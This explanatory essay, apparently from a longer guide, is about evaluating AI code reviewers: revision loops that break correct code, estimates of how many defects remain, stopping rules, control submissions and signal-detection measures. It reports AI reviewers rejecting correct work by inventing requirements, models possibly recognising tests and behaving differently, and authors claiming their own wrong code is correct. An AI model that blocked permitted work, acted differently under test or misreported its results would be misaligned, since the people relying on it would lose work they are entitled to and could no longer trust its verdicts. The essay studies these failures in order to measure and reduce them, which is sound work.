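By the end, the model had written a correct function and then replaced it with an incorrect one in 16% of the attempts. Anyone who looked only at the best version so far would miss this and see steady progress.

The percentages are enough to work out what happened at the second revision. The model fixed 4 of the 27 functions that were still wrong and broke 26 of the 123 that were correct. Gao and colleagues describe this with a simple equation. If q is the chance that the current version is correct, α the chance that a revision fixes a wrong version, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one, then

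change in q = (1 − q)α − qβ.

Suppose a function is already correct with probability q, and a revision fixes a wrong function with probability α and breaks a correct one with probability β. Another revision then does more harm than good on average when q is above α/(α + β). Here α was about 15% and β about 21%, so the threshold was 41%. The functions were correct 82% of the time, far above the threshold.

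The same reasoning applies when a reviewer blocks for many rounds. As the work improves, there are fewer flaws to fix, and a change is more likely to damage something that was already right. So a revision that made sense in round two may be more likely to hurt the work than help it in round seven, even if the author is just as careful.

The size of the loss probably doesn't apply to today's coding agents, because Qwen2.5-7B is small and old. In a related experiment by Gao and colleagues, all five of its losses with up-to-date results occurred because it declared the work done and returned no code. A better-designed system would have treated that as leaving the code unchanged. The decline also depended on what the model saw. When it learned only whether the tests had passed, the share of correct functions did not fall (70.0%, 70.0% and 72.0%).

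Outdated objections did much more damage. Gao and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, correct functions and a test report. The model broke the function in 4 of 135 attempts when the report described the current code, and in 34 when it described an earlier, faulty version. In one cipher task, the correct function shifted letters by four places, but an earlier version had shifted them by 12. After reading the old report, the smaller model changed the four back to 12 in all five attempts.

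AI reviewers often report defects that the author has already fixed, as the models in Zheng and colleagues' study did. An author who trusts such a report may bring the defect back, and the reviewer will then be right to object in the next round. Recording which version each piece of evidence came from would prevent most of these mistakes.

Repeated repair can also break security settings. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied 5,968 cases in which a model wrote a cloud configuration and then revised it up to five times in response to automated checks. In 13.8% of them, at least one security check that had passed failed after a repair. Most of these cases are ambiguous, because one check can cover several parts of a configuration. If a check passes for one storage folder and fails for another, it counts as both a pass and a failure. The figure is 3.3% if we count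 only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. The true rate is probably in between, because the stricter count misses repairs that break one folder out of two.

The repairs that broke something changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. About 37% of the broken checks passed again later, usually after the next repair. A principal who sees a defect come back should therefore look at how much the author rewrote, and ask for smaller fixes.

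The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.1% after three repairs, then to 83.4% after four, and fell to 82.6% after five. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three. The evidence for stopping at exactly three is fairly weak, because configurations that passed every check dropped out, so the later averages cover fewer and probably harder cases. The general pattern that most of the benefit comes early is more believable. Results for ordinary code can be worse. Agyekum and Santos cite Shukla and colleagues, who found 37.6% more vulnerabilities in C and Java programs after five rounds of AI revision.

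### Estimating how many defects remain

These counts cover only the defects that a reviewer found. To estimate how many were missed, one can compare two reviewers who examine the same version without seeing each other's findings. Suppose the first finds 12 real defects and the second finds 10, including 8 of the first reviewer's 12. The second reviewer therefore found two thirds of the defects that the first one found. If it also found two thirds of all defects, its 10 imply a total of about 15. Together the reviewers found 14 different defects, which leaves about one that neither found.

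In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ defects and have m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Biologists use this formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. The formula breaks down when the lists have nothing in common. A version by Chapman avoids this. An earlier study, described in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), used it to estimate the number of links in a citation graph:

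N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

In the example it gives 14.9.

The idea came to software through testing. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001), Mills proposed in 1972 to plant artificial defects in a program and see what share of them the testers found. A year later, Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in inspections, where people read a document to find faults, to 1992, when Eick and colleagues tried it on 13 inspections. They didn't know how many defects the documents had, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

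The simple formula assumes that the reviewers work independently, that every defect is equally easy to find, and that every item on the lists is a real defect. AI reviewers can violate all three assumptions at once. The table shows how this would affect the example.

| Situation | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total | Actual defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 12 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
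| Each reviewer adds three false objections of its own | 15 | 13 | 8 | 24 | 15 |
| Both add the same three false objections | 15 | 13 | 11 | 18 | 15 |
| Ten more defects exist that neither reviewer can see | 12 | 10 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Ten defects are easy (each reviewer finds 90%) and ten are hard (20%) | 11 | 11 | 8.5 | 14 | 20 |

False alarms that differ between the reviewers make the work look much worse than it is, which could prolong a block needlessly. Checking the objections before counting them fixes this. Counting one defect as two because the reviewers described it in different words has a similar effect, since it shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate.

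Shared blind spots are more dangerous because they make bad work look finished, and checking the objections won't reveal them. They are also common. Gao and colleagues had two Qwen models of different sizes judge repaired programs, and each accepted 70%. On the programs that were wrong, their mistakes had a correlation of 0.64. A Qwen model and a DeepSeek model made nearly unrelated mistakes, with a correlation of 0.02, but 24% of the programs the DeepSeek model accepted were wrong, compared with 4% for the better Qwen model. So a reviewer from a different company doesn't necessarily give a useful second opinion.

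Calboreanu's test of four companies' models is better evidence for mixing them. Each model made three checks of a short set of documents containing five planted defects. Grok 4.3 missed the same defect every time, so repeating its check didn't help, while the other three models always found it.

The method works only moderately well with human reviewers. Briand and colleagues tested several estimators on inspections by professionals at NASA, using documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard of a typical error no greater than 20%. With three inspectors, the best estimator's results were typically 27% too low.

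They recommend having at least four reviewers and using an estimator called the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k reviewers, the estimate is the number of different defects found plus (k − 1)/k times the number that only one reviewer found. If four reviewers found 14 different defects, and four of those were each found by only one reviewer, the estimate would be 14 + ¾ × 4 = 17.

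Adding AI reviewers is easy, but *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) found that going from one reviewer to three increased false alarms as well as the number of important bugs found. There is also little direct evidence on how accurate these estimates are for AI reviewers. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies the two-reviewer formula to AI-assisted work, but only to interpret results afterward.

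The method works best in round one, when there are enough defects for the overlap between reviewers' findings to be informative. In Briand and colleagues' tests, accuracy improved most as the number of defects rose from six to 12. By round seven of a long block, two reviewers may find one defect between them or none, which is too few for any formula to be much use.

### When to stop

Software teams have tried several ways of deciding whether to inspect again. Some let the inspectors decide. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich) studied inspectors' own estimates of the share of defects they had found, and Briand and colleagues report that these estimates had a median error of zero. AI reviewers are often badly calibrated, so they may not do as well. Other teams set a normal range for the number of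 defects per page and inspect again if the count falls outside it. Briand and colleagues warn that this tempts inspectors to find only enough defects to pass. A quota of faults similarly tempts an AI reviewer to invent some.

Limiting an AI reviewer to a fixed number of rounds is the simplest rule, and it guarantees that the review ends, but the limit doesn't depend on how many defects are left. A limit of three rounds would have left 16 of the 51 defects in Calboreanu's audit undiscovered, including all five serious ones. A limit is still useful if reaching it sends the dispute to the principal rather than automatically approving or rejecting the work.

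A stricter rule is to stop after two clean passes in a row. Abenhaïm used this rule, and Calboreanu recommends it despite having stopped after one clean pass. If three defects remain and the reviewer has an independent 50% chance of noticing each one on each pass, a single pass comes back clean 12.5% of the time and two in a row 1.6%. Both passes should cover the same version, since any edit in between could add a defect. The second pass should preferably come from a different model, because a reviewer with a blind spot can miss the same defect every time.

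The rule works badly with a noisy reviewer. If correct work passes with probability s, getting two clean passes in a row takes 1/s + 1/s² rounds on average. That is 2.2 rounds for the reviewer with the 6% false alarm rate and 26 for the gate with 30 independent checks. A pass should therefore count as clean if it produces no *verified* breach of the standard, even if the reviewer objected to something.

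Another option is to stop when the text no longer changes much. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) had one copy of a small model answer questions and another criticise the answers. Stopping once the meaning had barely changed for two rounds used 38% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than always running six rounds, with no measurable loss of quality. But the first draft scored slightly better than the version after six rounds, and none of the signals tested could identify the best draft. The rule is good for saving money but poor for judging safety, because an author who is stuck, or who rightly refuses to act on a false objection, also stops changing the text.

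Shrivastava also tried stopping as soon as the critic approved the answer, but this saved nothing because the critic almost never approved one within six rounds. Letting the model that wrote the answer decide when to stop is no better. When Gao and colleagues replayed their 900 sequences of revisions and stopped each one once the model declared its own code correct, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. That fell to 2.4% when they also required the code to pass the tests the model could see.

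An estimate of the remaining defects comes closest to answering the manager's question, but it requires several reasonably independent reviewers and a fair number of defects. It also tends to be too low, so it is more useful as a reason to continue than as a reason to stop. If two reviewers of the first version find ten verified defects each and only two are the same, the estimated total is 50. That leaves 32 still to be found, so a long series of valid objections would be unsurprising.

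For most blocks, it is probably best to require two clean passes by different reviewers and to limit the number of rounds, after which the principal decides. The company should also keep the last version that passed its checks, so that the only loss from a bad revision is time. In the logging case, the author changed no code between rounds six and seven, and neither round produced a verified breach of the standard. The same reviewer did both rounds, so the manager should have a different model read that version once, while someone with access to the live servers runs the full-load test.

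## Testing the reviewer on work of known quality

Checking the objections to the logging change shows only how the reviewer did on one piece of work. To find out how often the reviewer rejects good work in general, the company can send it *control submissions*, or controls, which are pieces of work of known quality. If the reviewer also rejects most of the acceptable controls, its seven rejections of the logging change are weak evidence that anything is wrong with the change.

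### Preparing the controls

The company needs both acceptable and defective work. Past changes are good examples of acceptable work if they have run without trouble and someone has recently checked them against the written standard. The most realistic defective work is old code from just before someone fixed a serious bug. The company can also plant defects. For example, an engineer could take working batch-saving code and remove the line that strips access keys from error messages.

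A useful test includes an acceptable and a defective version of the same work. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) uses 360 software issues, each with one patch that passed the tests and one that failed them, so a reviewer gains nothing by rejecting every patch for the issues that look difficult. It also uses different software projects for calibration and for the final test. Similarly, a company that adjusts the reviewer's instructions until the reviewer does well on one set of controls should use a new set to find out whether the reviewer has improved.

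The test itself could go like this:

1. Before any review, write down the correct verdict on each control and describe the defect, if there is one.
2. Give the controls the same format, author names and notes as ordinary work, and send them in a few at a time among real submissions.
3. Keep the answers away from the reviewer and from whoever writes its instructions.
4. Add a separate stop after the gate, so that a defective control can't go live if the reviewer approves it.
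5. Send some controls through again, unchanged, in a new session.
6. Record each verdict and whether the objection named the real defect.

The reviewer should keep its usual instructions throughout, because small changes in wording can alter its verdicts, as Jin and Chen warn. Some acceptable controls should also be submitted with a history of six earlier rejections. If the reviewer approves a change without the history but rejects it with one, the earlier rejections are probably influencing its verdict.

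### Telling good work from bad

A reviewer can reject more defective work because it has become better at recognising defects, or because it has become more willing to reject any work. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that each piece of work gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a defect, and that the reviewer rejects the work when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Defective work produces more evidence on average, but some sound work produces more than some defective work does.

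Let H be the share of defective work that the reviewer rejects (one minus the miss rate) and F the false alarm rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average evidence from defective work and the average evidence from acceptable work. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell the two kinds of work apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the reviewer's threshold for rejecting work, relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative for a reviewer that rejects readily and positive for a lenient one.

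Suppose a strict but discerning reviewer rejects 98% of defective work and 10% of acceptable work. Its d′ is 2.05 + 1.28 = 3.3, and its c is −½ × (2.05 − 1.28) = −0.4. The table compares this reviewer with a lenient one, before and after someone tells the lenient one to be stricter.

| Reviewer | Defective work rejected | Acceptable work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict but discerning | 98% | 10% | 3.3 | −0.4 |
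| Lenient | 40% | 10% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The lenient reviewer, told to be stricter | 90% | 60% | 1.0 | −0.8 |

The instruction more than doubled the share of defects the reviewer caught, but the reviewer is no better at telling good work from bad. Its rejections have also become less informative. A rejection multiplies the odds that the work is defective by H/F, which is 9.8 for the discerning reviewer and 1.5 for the one that merely rejects more. If a change has a 50% chance of being defective, a rejection raises that chance to 91% for the discerning reviewer and 60% for the other.

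*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models can discriminate equally well but need different remedies because their thresholds differ. Poor discrimination (a low d′) calls for a more capable reviewer or better evidence, while a badly placed threshold calls for different instructions. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

The threshold can move for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. They kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and changed only the assistant's account of how it had checked its answer. When the evidence didn't identify the restaurant it described, adding a detailed account raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. The models caught at least 99% of the errors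 either way. Their c fell from −0.9 to −1.6, while their d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7, although d′ is hard to measure when a reviewer catches nearly every error.

A Qwen3 model rejected 58% of the correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate account, which also included a claim that one of the requirements had been double-checked. The two Claude Opus models' rejection rates changed much less. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant's name cut the Qwen3 model's 96% rate to 65%.

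After several rejections, an author will tend to attach longer descriptions of everything it has checked. Some reviewers may respond by rejecting more, which could easily make a long block worse. The control submissions should therefore come with notes as long as those in the disputed one.

### Twelve models on hardware designs

Mahmud used 114 pairs of circuit designs written in the hardware language Verilog. A code-writing model had made the bug by mistake in 97 pairs, and engineers had inserted it by hand in the other 17. Mahmud confirmed the labels by simulation. Each reviewer saw a specification and one design at a time, and couldn't run anything.

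Across all twelve models, the false rejection rates of 2% to 59% mentioned earlier came to 325 rejected designs, against only 59 missed bugs. Here are five of the twelve, with d′ and c calculated from Mahmud's counts:

| Model | Bugs missed (of 114) | Correct designs rejected (of 114) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
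| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

Gemini caught every bug, and z(100%) is infinite, so its row uses a standard correction described in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022). The correction subtracts half an item from a perfect score, which makes Gemini's score 113.5 out of 114.

Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 missed the same number of bugs, so a test with only defective controls would have rated them equal, but GPT-5.4 rejected 33 correct designs and Haiku only two. GPT-4.1 and Llama both rejected a lot of good work, for different reasons. GPT-4.1 has an extremely low threshold for rejecting a design, while Llama has trouble telling good designs from bad ones. When GPT-4.1 had to write its reasons before its verdict, it rejected 19% of the correct designs instead of 59%, but it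 missed 9% of the bugs instead of 2%. Most of that change was in its threshold (c), which rose from −1.2 to −0.2, while its ability to tell good designs from bad ones (d′) rose only from 1.9 to 2.2.

According to Mahmud, the false rejections came from misreading Verilog's rules, inventing requirements that weren't in the specification, and objecting to legal but unfashionable code. Longer designs with several parts triggered the most false rejections.

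A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will also reject most defective work, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the defect. Mahmud therefore checked the explanations behind all 1,309 correct rejections, and 94% named the real bug. Llama did much worse. Of all the buggy designs, it rejected 74% but correctly explained the bug in only 41%, so scoring only its verdicts would have made it look nearly twice as useful as it was.

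Mahmud relied mostly on other models to judge the explanations, and these judges favoured explanations from their own company's models by up to nine percentage points. A company that uses a model for this job should test it too. Farrag tested the judges on 30 genuine explanations of bugs and 30 that another model had rewritten to blame an unchanged line of the same program. The judges classified all 60 correctly.

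### Three Claude models on 90 software patches

*More Effort or a Different Model?*, by Shen, Zhang and colleagues, describes a harder test. Coding agents wrote its 90 patches to fix reported problems in the web framework Django. All the patches had passed the project's original tests, but many were wrong in ways that stricter tests or a closer reading exposed. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at three effort levels, which affect how much a model thinks and checks before answering. The models could read the surrounding code and run tests.

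The researchers ended up with 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones. The values of d′ and c below follow from their counts.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | d′ | c | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 1.7 | 0.7 | 12.0 cents |
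| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 cents |

The models were lenient at every effort setting, and no setting would have made them a reliable gate. More effort helped all three models catch more wrong patches, but only the Opus result comes from a preregistered test. For Opus, nearly all of the benefit came from raising effort from low to medium, which cost 41 cents per extra wrong patch caught. Going from medium to high cost $2.30 per extra catch.

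Haiku's results show why both kinds of error matter. At medium effort it caught eight more wrong patches than at low effort but also rejected five more correct ones, so it seems to have become stricter without getting better at telling correct patches from wrong ones. At high effort it improved on both counts compared with medium. These differences come from a handful of patches, and a reply in the wrong format counted as a rejection, so they may not hold up in a larger test.

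The nine settings produced 27 false alarms in total, and Shen and colleagues examined what each one claimed:

| Claim behind the rejection | False alarms |
|---|---|
| A real defect that Django's official fix shares | 18 |
| A real defect outside what the problem report asked for | 5 |
| A real defect within what the report asked for | 1 |
| A defect that doesn't exist | 1 |
| A claim that the coders couldn't verify | 2 |

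So 24 of the 27 "false alarms" described a real defect, although language models classified the claims and no person checked their work. The reviewers had mostly applied a stricter standard than Django's own developers, who had accepted the same flaw in the official fix. Most of these objections, like the one about signatures in the logging case, were true but outside the standard. A reviewer like this needs a clearer standard, but a company that saw only the false alarm rate might conclude that it invents faults.

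The verdicts also didn't show everything the reviewers had noticed. Of the 205 reviews that rejected a wrong patch, 146 named the defect that made it wrong. But 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch also named the defect, and the reviewer apparently decided that it didn't matter.

Opus at high effort may have been right to accept some of the 55 patches counted as wrong. A Claude model judged that the problem report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of them, and didn't require it for 32. Opus accepted one of the six and 17 of the 32. Its miss rate could therefore be anywhere from about 17% to 45%, depending on which patches deserved rejection.

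The labels were also hard to settle. The researchers first labelled 60 patches wrong and 30 correct, based only on the stricter tests. After the reviews, they rechecked all 90 and changed 11 labels, eight from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. This cut the false alarm rate of Opus at high effort from 17% (5 of 30) to 6% (2 of 35). A larger comparison of 12 models in the same paper lists 51 wrong patches and 39 correct ones, so at least four more labels seem to have changed.

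In that larger comparison, Gemini 4 Neon at high effort accepted 10% of the wrong patches and rejected 33% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of about −0.4. Opus at high effort has almost the same d′ in the table above, but a c of 0.7. The labels differ slightly between the two sets of figures, but the models appear to be about equally good at telling right from wrong, although Gemini rejects patches much more readily.

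### Sending the same work twice

Repeating a review shows how much its verdict depends on chance. When Shen and colleagues had Opus repeat 20 reviews at high effort, none of the verdicts changed. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the Claude Opus models gave conflicting decisions on about 1% of the cases they judged three times, while MiniMax M2.5 did so on 17%. Detailed scores can be much less stable than yes-or-no verdicts. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model scored 19 proposed code changes three times each and gave only five of them the same overall score every time. For ten, its scores differed by at least a full point.

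*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) tests an AI judge by giving it two identical texts and checking whether it prefers one. The manager could adapt this by resubmitting the logging code unchanged as a new revision. If the reviewer then reports that the revision fixed or broke something, it is describing changes that don't exist.

Human reviewers aren't very consistent either. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, twice sent a sample of papers to two committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment, in which the committees didn't know that a paper had been duplicated. They disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

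Many of these papers were borderline, and committees had to judge novelty and importance as well as correctness, so two people should agree more often on a question like whether a log contains access keys. Flagging papers for ethics review is closer to safety review, and the committees rarely agreed on which papers to flag. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Committee leaders also rarely changed their minds when the organisers showed them the other committee's reviews of papers the two had disagreed on. Only 7% of their answers conceded that the other committee was right.

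The committees in the 2014 experiment disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, came from personal opinion. They also warn that consistency doesn't prove quality. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. An AI reviewer that rejects the same good work every time is also consistent but wrong, and a vote among its repeated reviews won't help. In Mahmud's tests, a majority vote over five reviews by the same model never improved accuracy.

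### How many controls are enough

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a share f of acceptable work (its false alarm rate), it will approve n acceptable controls in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the chance of approving 30 in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a reviewer with a perfect record on 30 controls could still have a rate of about 10%. In general, no false alarms in n controls rules out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. It takes 60 clean results to rule out a rate above 5%, and 300 to rule out one above 1%.

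The results for Opus have the same problem. Opus wrongly rejected two of 35 correct patches, a rate of 6%, but the 95% range runs from about 2% to 19%. With ten times as many patches and the same rate, the range would narrow to between 4% and 9%. The 20 repeat reviews are also inconclusive, because a reviewer that changed its verdict 16% of the time could still have produced 20 matching pairs.

Comparing two reviewers takes even more controls. Each reviewer needs about 140 acceptable controls for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% false alarm rate and a 15% one. Giving both reviewers the same controls usually reduces the number needed. Repeat reviews of one control don't count as extra controls, because a reviewer tends to make the same mistake each time.

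At 12 cents each, 300 reviews by Opus at high effort would cost $36. Finding 300 pieces of work whose quality someone has carefully checked costs far more, so most companies would have to build up their controls over months.

Once a company knows the false alarm rate f and the miss rate m, it can also estimate the base rate of defects in ordinary submissions. If the reviewer rejects a share r of ordinary work, the base rate is

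b = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction for AI judges generally, along with a confidence interval. If the reviewer rejects 14% of submissions and both error rates are 10%, then the base rate b is 0.04/0.8, or 5%. But if the false alarm rate is 12%, b falls to 2.6%. A company with only 35 acceptable controls can't tell a 10% false alarm rate from a 12% one.

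### How the test can mislead

Even a few wrong labels can ruin the measurement of a good reviewer. If a share e of the "acceptable" controls are really defective, the measured false alarm rate will be

(1 − e)f + e(1 − m).

Suppose a reviewer's true false alarm rate is 2%, its miss rate is 10%, and one in twenty controls labelled acceptable has a hidden defect. The measured false alarm rate will be 6.4%, more than three times the true rate, and most of the apparent false alarms will be correct rejections.

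The labels in these tests are sometimes wrong. Correcting them in Farrag's study cut the measured false rejection rate by more than half. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of designs but found that in six of them the "buggy" design was sound and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the models had supposedly missed. In another pair, all twelve models rejected the "correct" design because it contradicted its specification.

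Someone who doesn't know the reviewer's verdicts should recheck the labels on every control, or on a random sample. Rechecking only the controls where the reviewer disagreed with the label biases the result in the reviewer's favour, because it corrects wrong labels that counted against the reviewer and leaves in place any that helped it.

Planted defects can make a reviewer look better than it is. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug and an artificial one made by changing a single operator or value. Across 504 reviews of each kind, the twelve models missed the real bug 28 times and the artificial one nine times. Mahmud suggests that the artificial bugs stand out because they change one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bugs sit inside code that it wrote to look right. The false rejection rate was about the same in both tests, so planted defects mainly distort the miss rate.

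The reviewer may also recognise the test and behave differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that this could make test results unreliable for predicting how a model behaves in real use. The institute collected records of its staff's ordinary work with a coding agent to check whether models could tell real use from a test. A company could run a similar check by giving a separate copy of the reviewer's model a mixture of controls and real submissions and asking it to sort them. If the copy does no better than chance, the controls are probably realistic enough. Some tests will remain recognisable because the situation itself is unusual, as when the reviewer is asked to approve a plan for testing a dangerous model.

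A reviewer may also recognize test material taken from public sources. Given only the problem report, Opus could reproduce every missing line of Django's official fix for 38 of 67 problems. It was worse at spotting wrong patches for these problems. At high effort, it accepted 57% of those patches, compared with 31% for problems whose fixes it remembered partly. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may compare a patch with the fix it remembers instead of checking the code, although the fully remembered problems may just have been harder. Testing the reviewer on private work that it can't have seen in training avoids this problem.

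Controls that are too easy may be the most common problem, since simple cases are the easiest to label. In the two large tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the bugs in Mahmud's hardware designs but between 51% and 78% of the wrong Django patches. Each figure may be accurate for its own kind of work, but it would not reliably predict the other. For the logging dispute, the company should choose controls that involve crashes, simultaneous writes and access keys, in changes of about the same size.

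For rare and complicated work, there may be too few past cases to test the reviewer this way. A company that has approved only four plans for testing dangerous models could use all four as acceptable controls. Even if the reviewer approved every one, its false alarm rate could still be about 50%.

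## Weighing false alarms against missed defects

By testing its reviewer on control submissions, a company can measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms and how often it misses defects. To choose a balance between the two, the company has to estimate how much harm each kind of error does.

### When an objection is worth raising

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for the value of a reviewer's finding:

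value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Let p be the probability that an objection is correct. Let S be the cost that a correct objection saves, V the cost of checking it, and F the further damage that a false one does, such as the time an author spends on a needless change. The objection is worth raising if

pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0,

which rearranges to

p > (V + F) / (S + F).

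Suppose an objection takes 10 minutes to check, a false one wastes another 30, and catching a defect now saves 300 minutes of work later. The reviewer should then raise any objection that is at least 12% likely to be correct (40/330). If catching the defect would save 10,000 minutes, or about a month of someone's working time, the threshold falls to 0.4% (40/10,030).

At that threshold, a reviewer could be wrong in 249 of 250 objections and still save slightly more time than the objections take up. Checking all 250 takes 2,500 minutes and the false ones waste another 7,470, for a total of 9,970 minutes, while the one correct objection saves 10,000. Very low precision can therefore be right when the possible harm is grave or irreversible.

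Ten minutes is a reasonable figure for a simple check. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industrial study, people took about 10 minutes to validate a warning from an automatic bug finder, and about three when a language model had explained it. A reviewer's comment can take far longer to check. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz described several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of checking showed they were right. If the check takes an hour, the threshold for the 300-minute defect rises from 12% to 27%.

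The threshold applies to each objection separately, while precision is an average over all of them. A reviewer that raises every concern more than 12% likely to be a real defect could easily have a precision of 50%. If its precision is only 12%, some of its objections are almost certainly below the threshold.

S is also easy to overestimate, because a real defect may never cause harm, or a later test may catch it. If a true objection concerns a 10,000-minute disaster that would happen only one time in 20, S is 500 minutes and the threshold is 7.5%.

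S also includes only the harm that rejecting the work would prevent. The objection in round seven of the logging case therefore isn't worth raising, however likely the disaster, because destroying every disk would wipe out the old system's log too. Without this condition, a reviewer could justify almost any objection by describing a big enough disaster. For the same reason, the principal should decide how much each kind of harm matters, preferably before the review starts.

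### The cost of another round

OpenAI's formula fits a comment that the author is free to ignore. An objection at a gate can also hold up the work for another round. If the round costs D whether or not the objection is correct, the threshold becomes

p > (V + F + D) / (S + F).

| Costs in minutes | Threshold if the defect costs 300 minutes | Threshold if it costs 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to check, 30 for a false alarm | 12% | 0.4% |
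| The same, with 60 to check | 27% | 0.9% |
| 10 to check, 30 for a false alarm, 120 for another round | 48% | 1.6% |
| The same, with 480 for another round | Never worth it | 5.2% |

If another round takes a full working day, the reviewer shouldn't block the work over a 300-minute defect, even when certain that the defect exists. The author can fix it after release. A 5% chance of the grave defect is still almost enough to justify the delay.

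The review is usually a small part of D. Anthropic says each run of its Code Review product takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so seven rounds would cost $105 to $175. Waiting can add much more. The logging company keeps paying for expensive storage until the change goes live, and if the blocked work were a fix for a security hole, every round would leave the hole open longer.

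Once one objection sends the work back, a second adds no delay. A reviewer that has a serious objection in round one should therefore also raise any it is unsure about. In rounds five, six and seven of the logging case, the reviewer raised only one objection per round, so each had to be serious enough to warrant a whole round by itself.

Delays can also affect other people's work. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes at the company, with a median review time 35% lower than for changes reviewed by people. The comparison is not quite fair, because RADAR handles only low-risk changes. Still, the paper makes a good point that getting routine changes through the queue faster leaves human reviewers more attention for risky ones.

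Reviews that take little effort can also attract more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Contributions and the maintainers' workload rose sharply at first. Contributions from people later declined, while those from bots stayed high. Reviews of people's contributions became faster, but bots' contributions took longer to review and merge.

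### Why OpenAI's reviewer favours precision

OpenAI accepted a modest drop in the share of bugs its code reviewer finds in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail, even when they are technically sound, because they are so impractical that people stop using them. They also point out that a correct comment can have negative value, for example if it reports a typo in a private research notebook.

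Users can adjust the balance between false alarms and missed defects by changing the reviewer's instructions. OpenAI's developers tried instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. When told to share as many as possible, the reviewer found more real bugs but also raised more false alarms.

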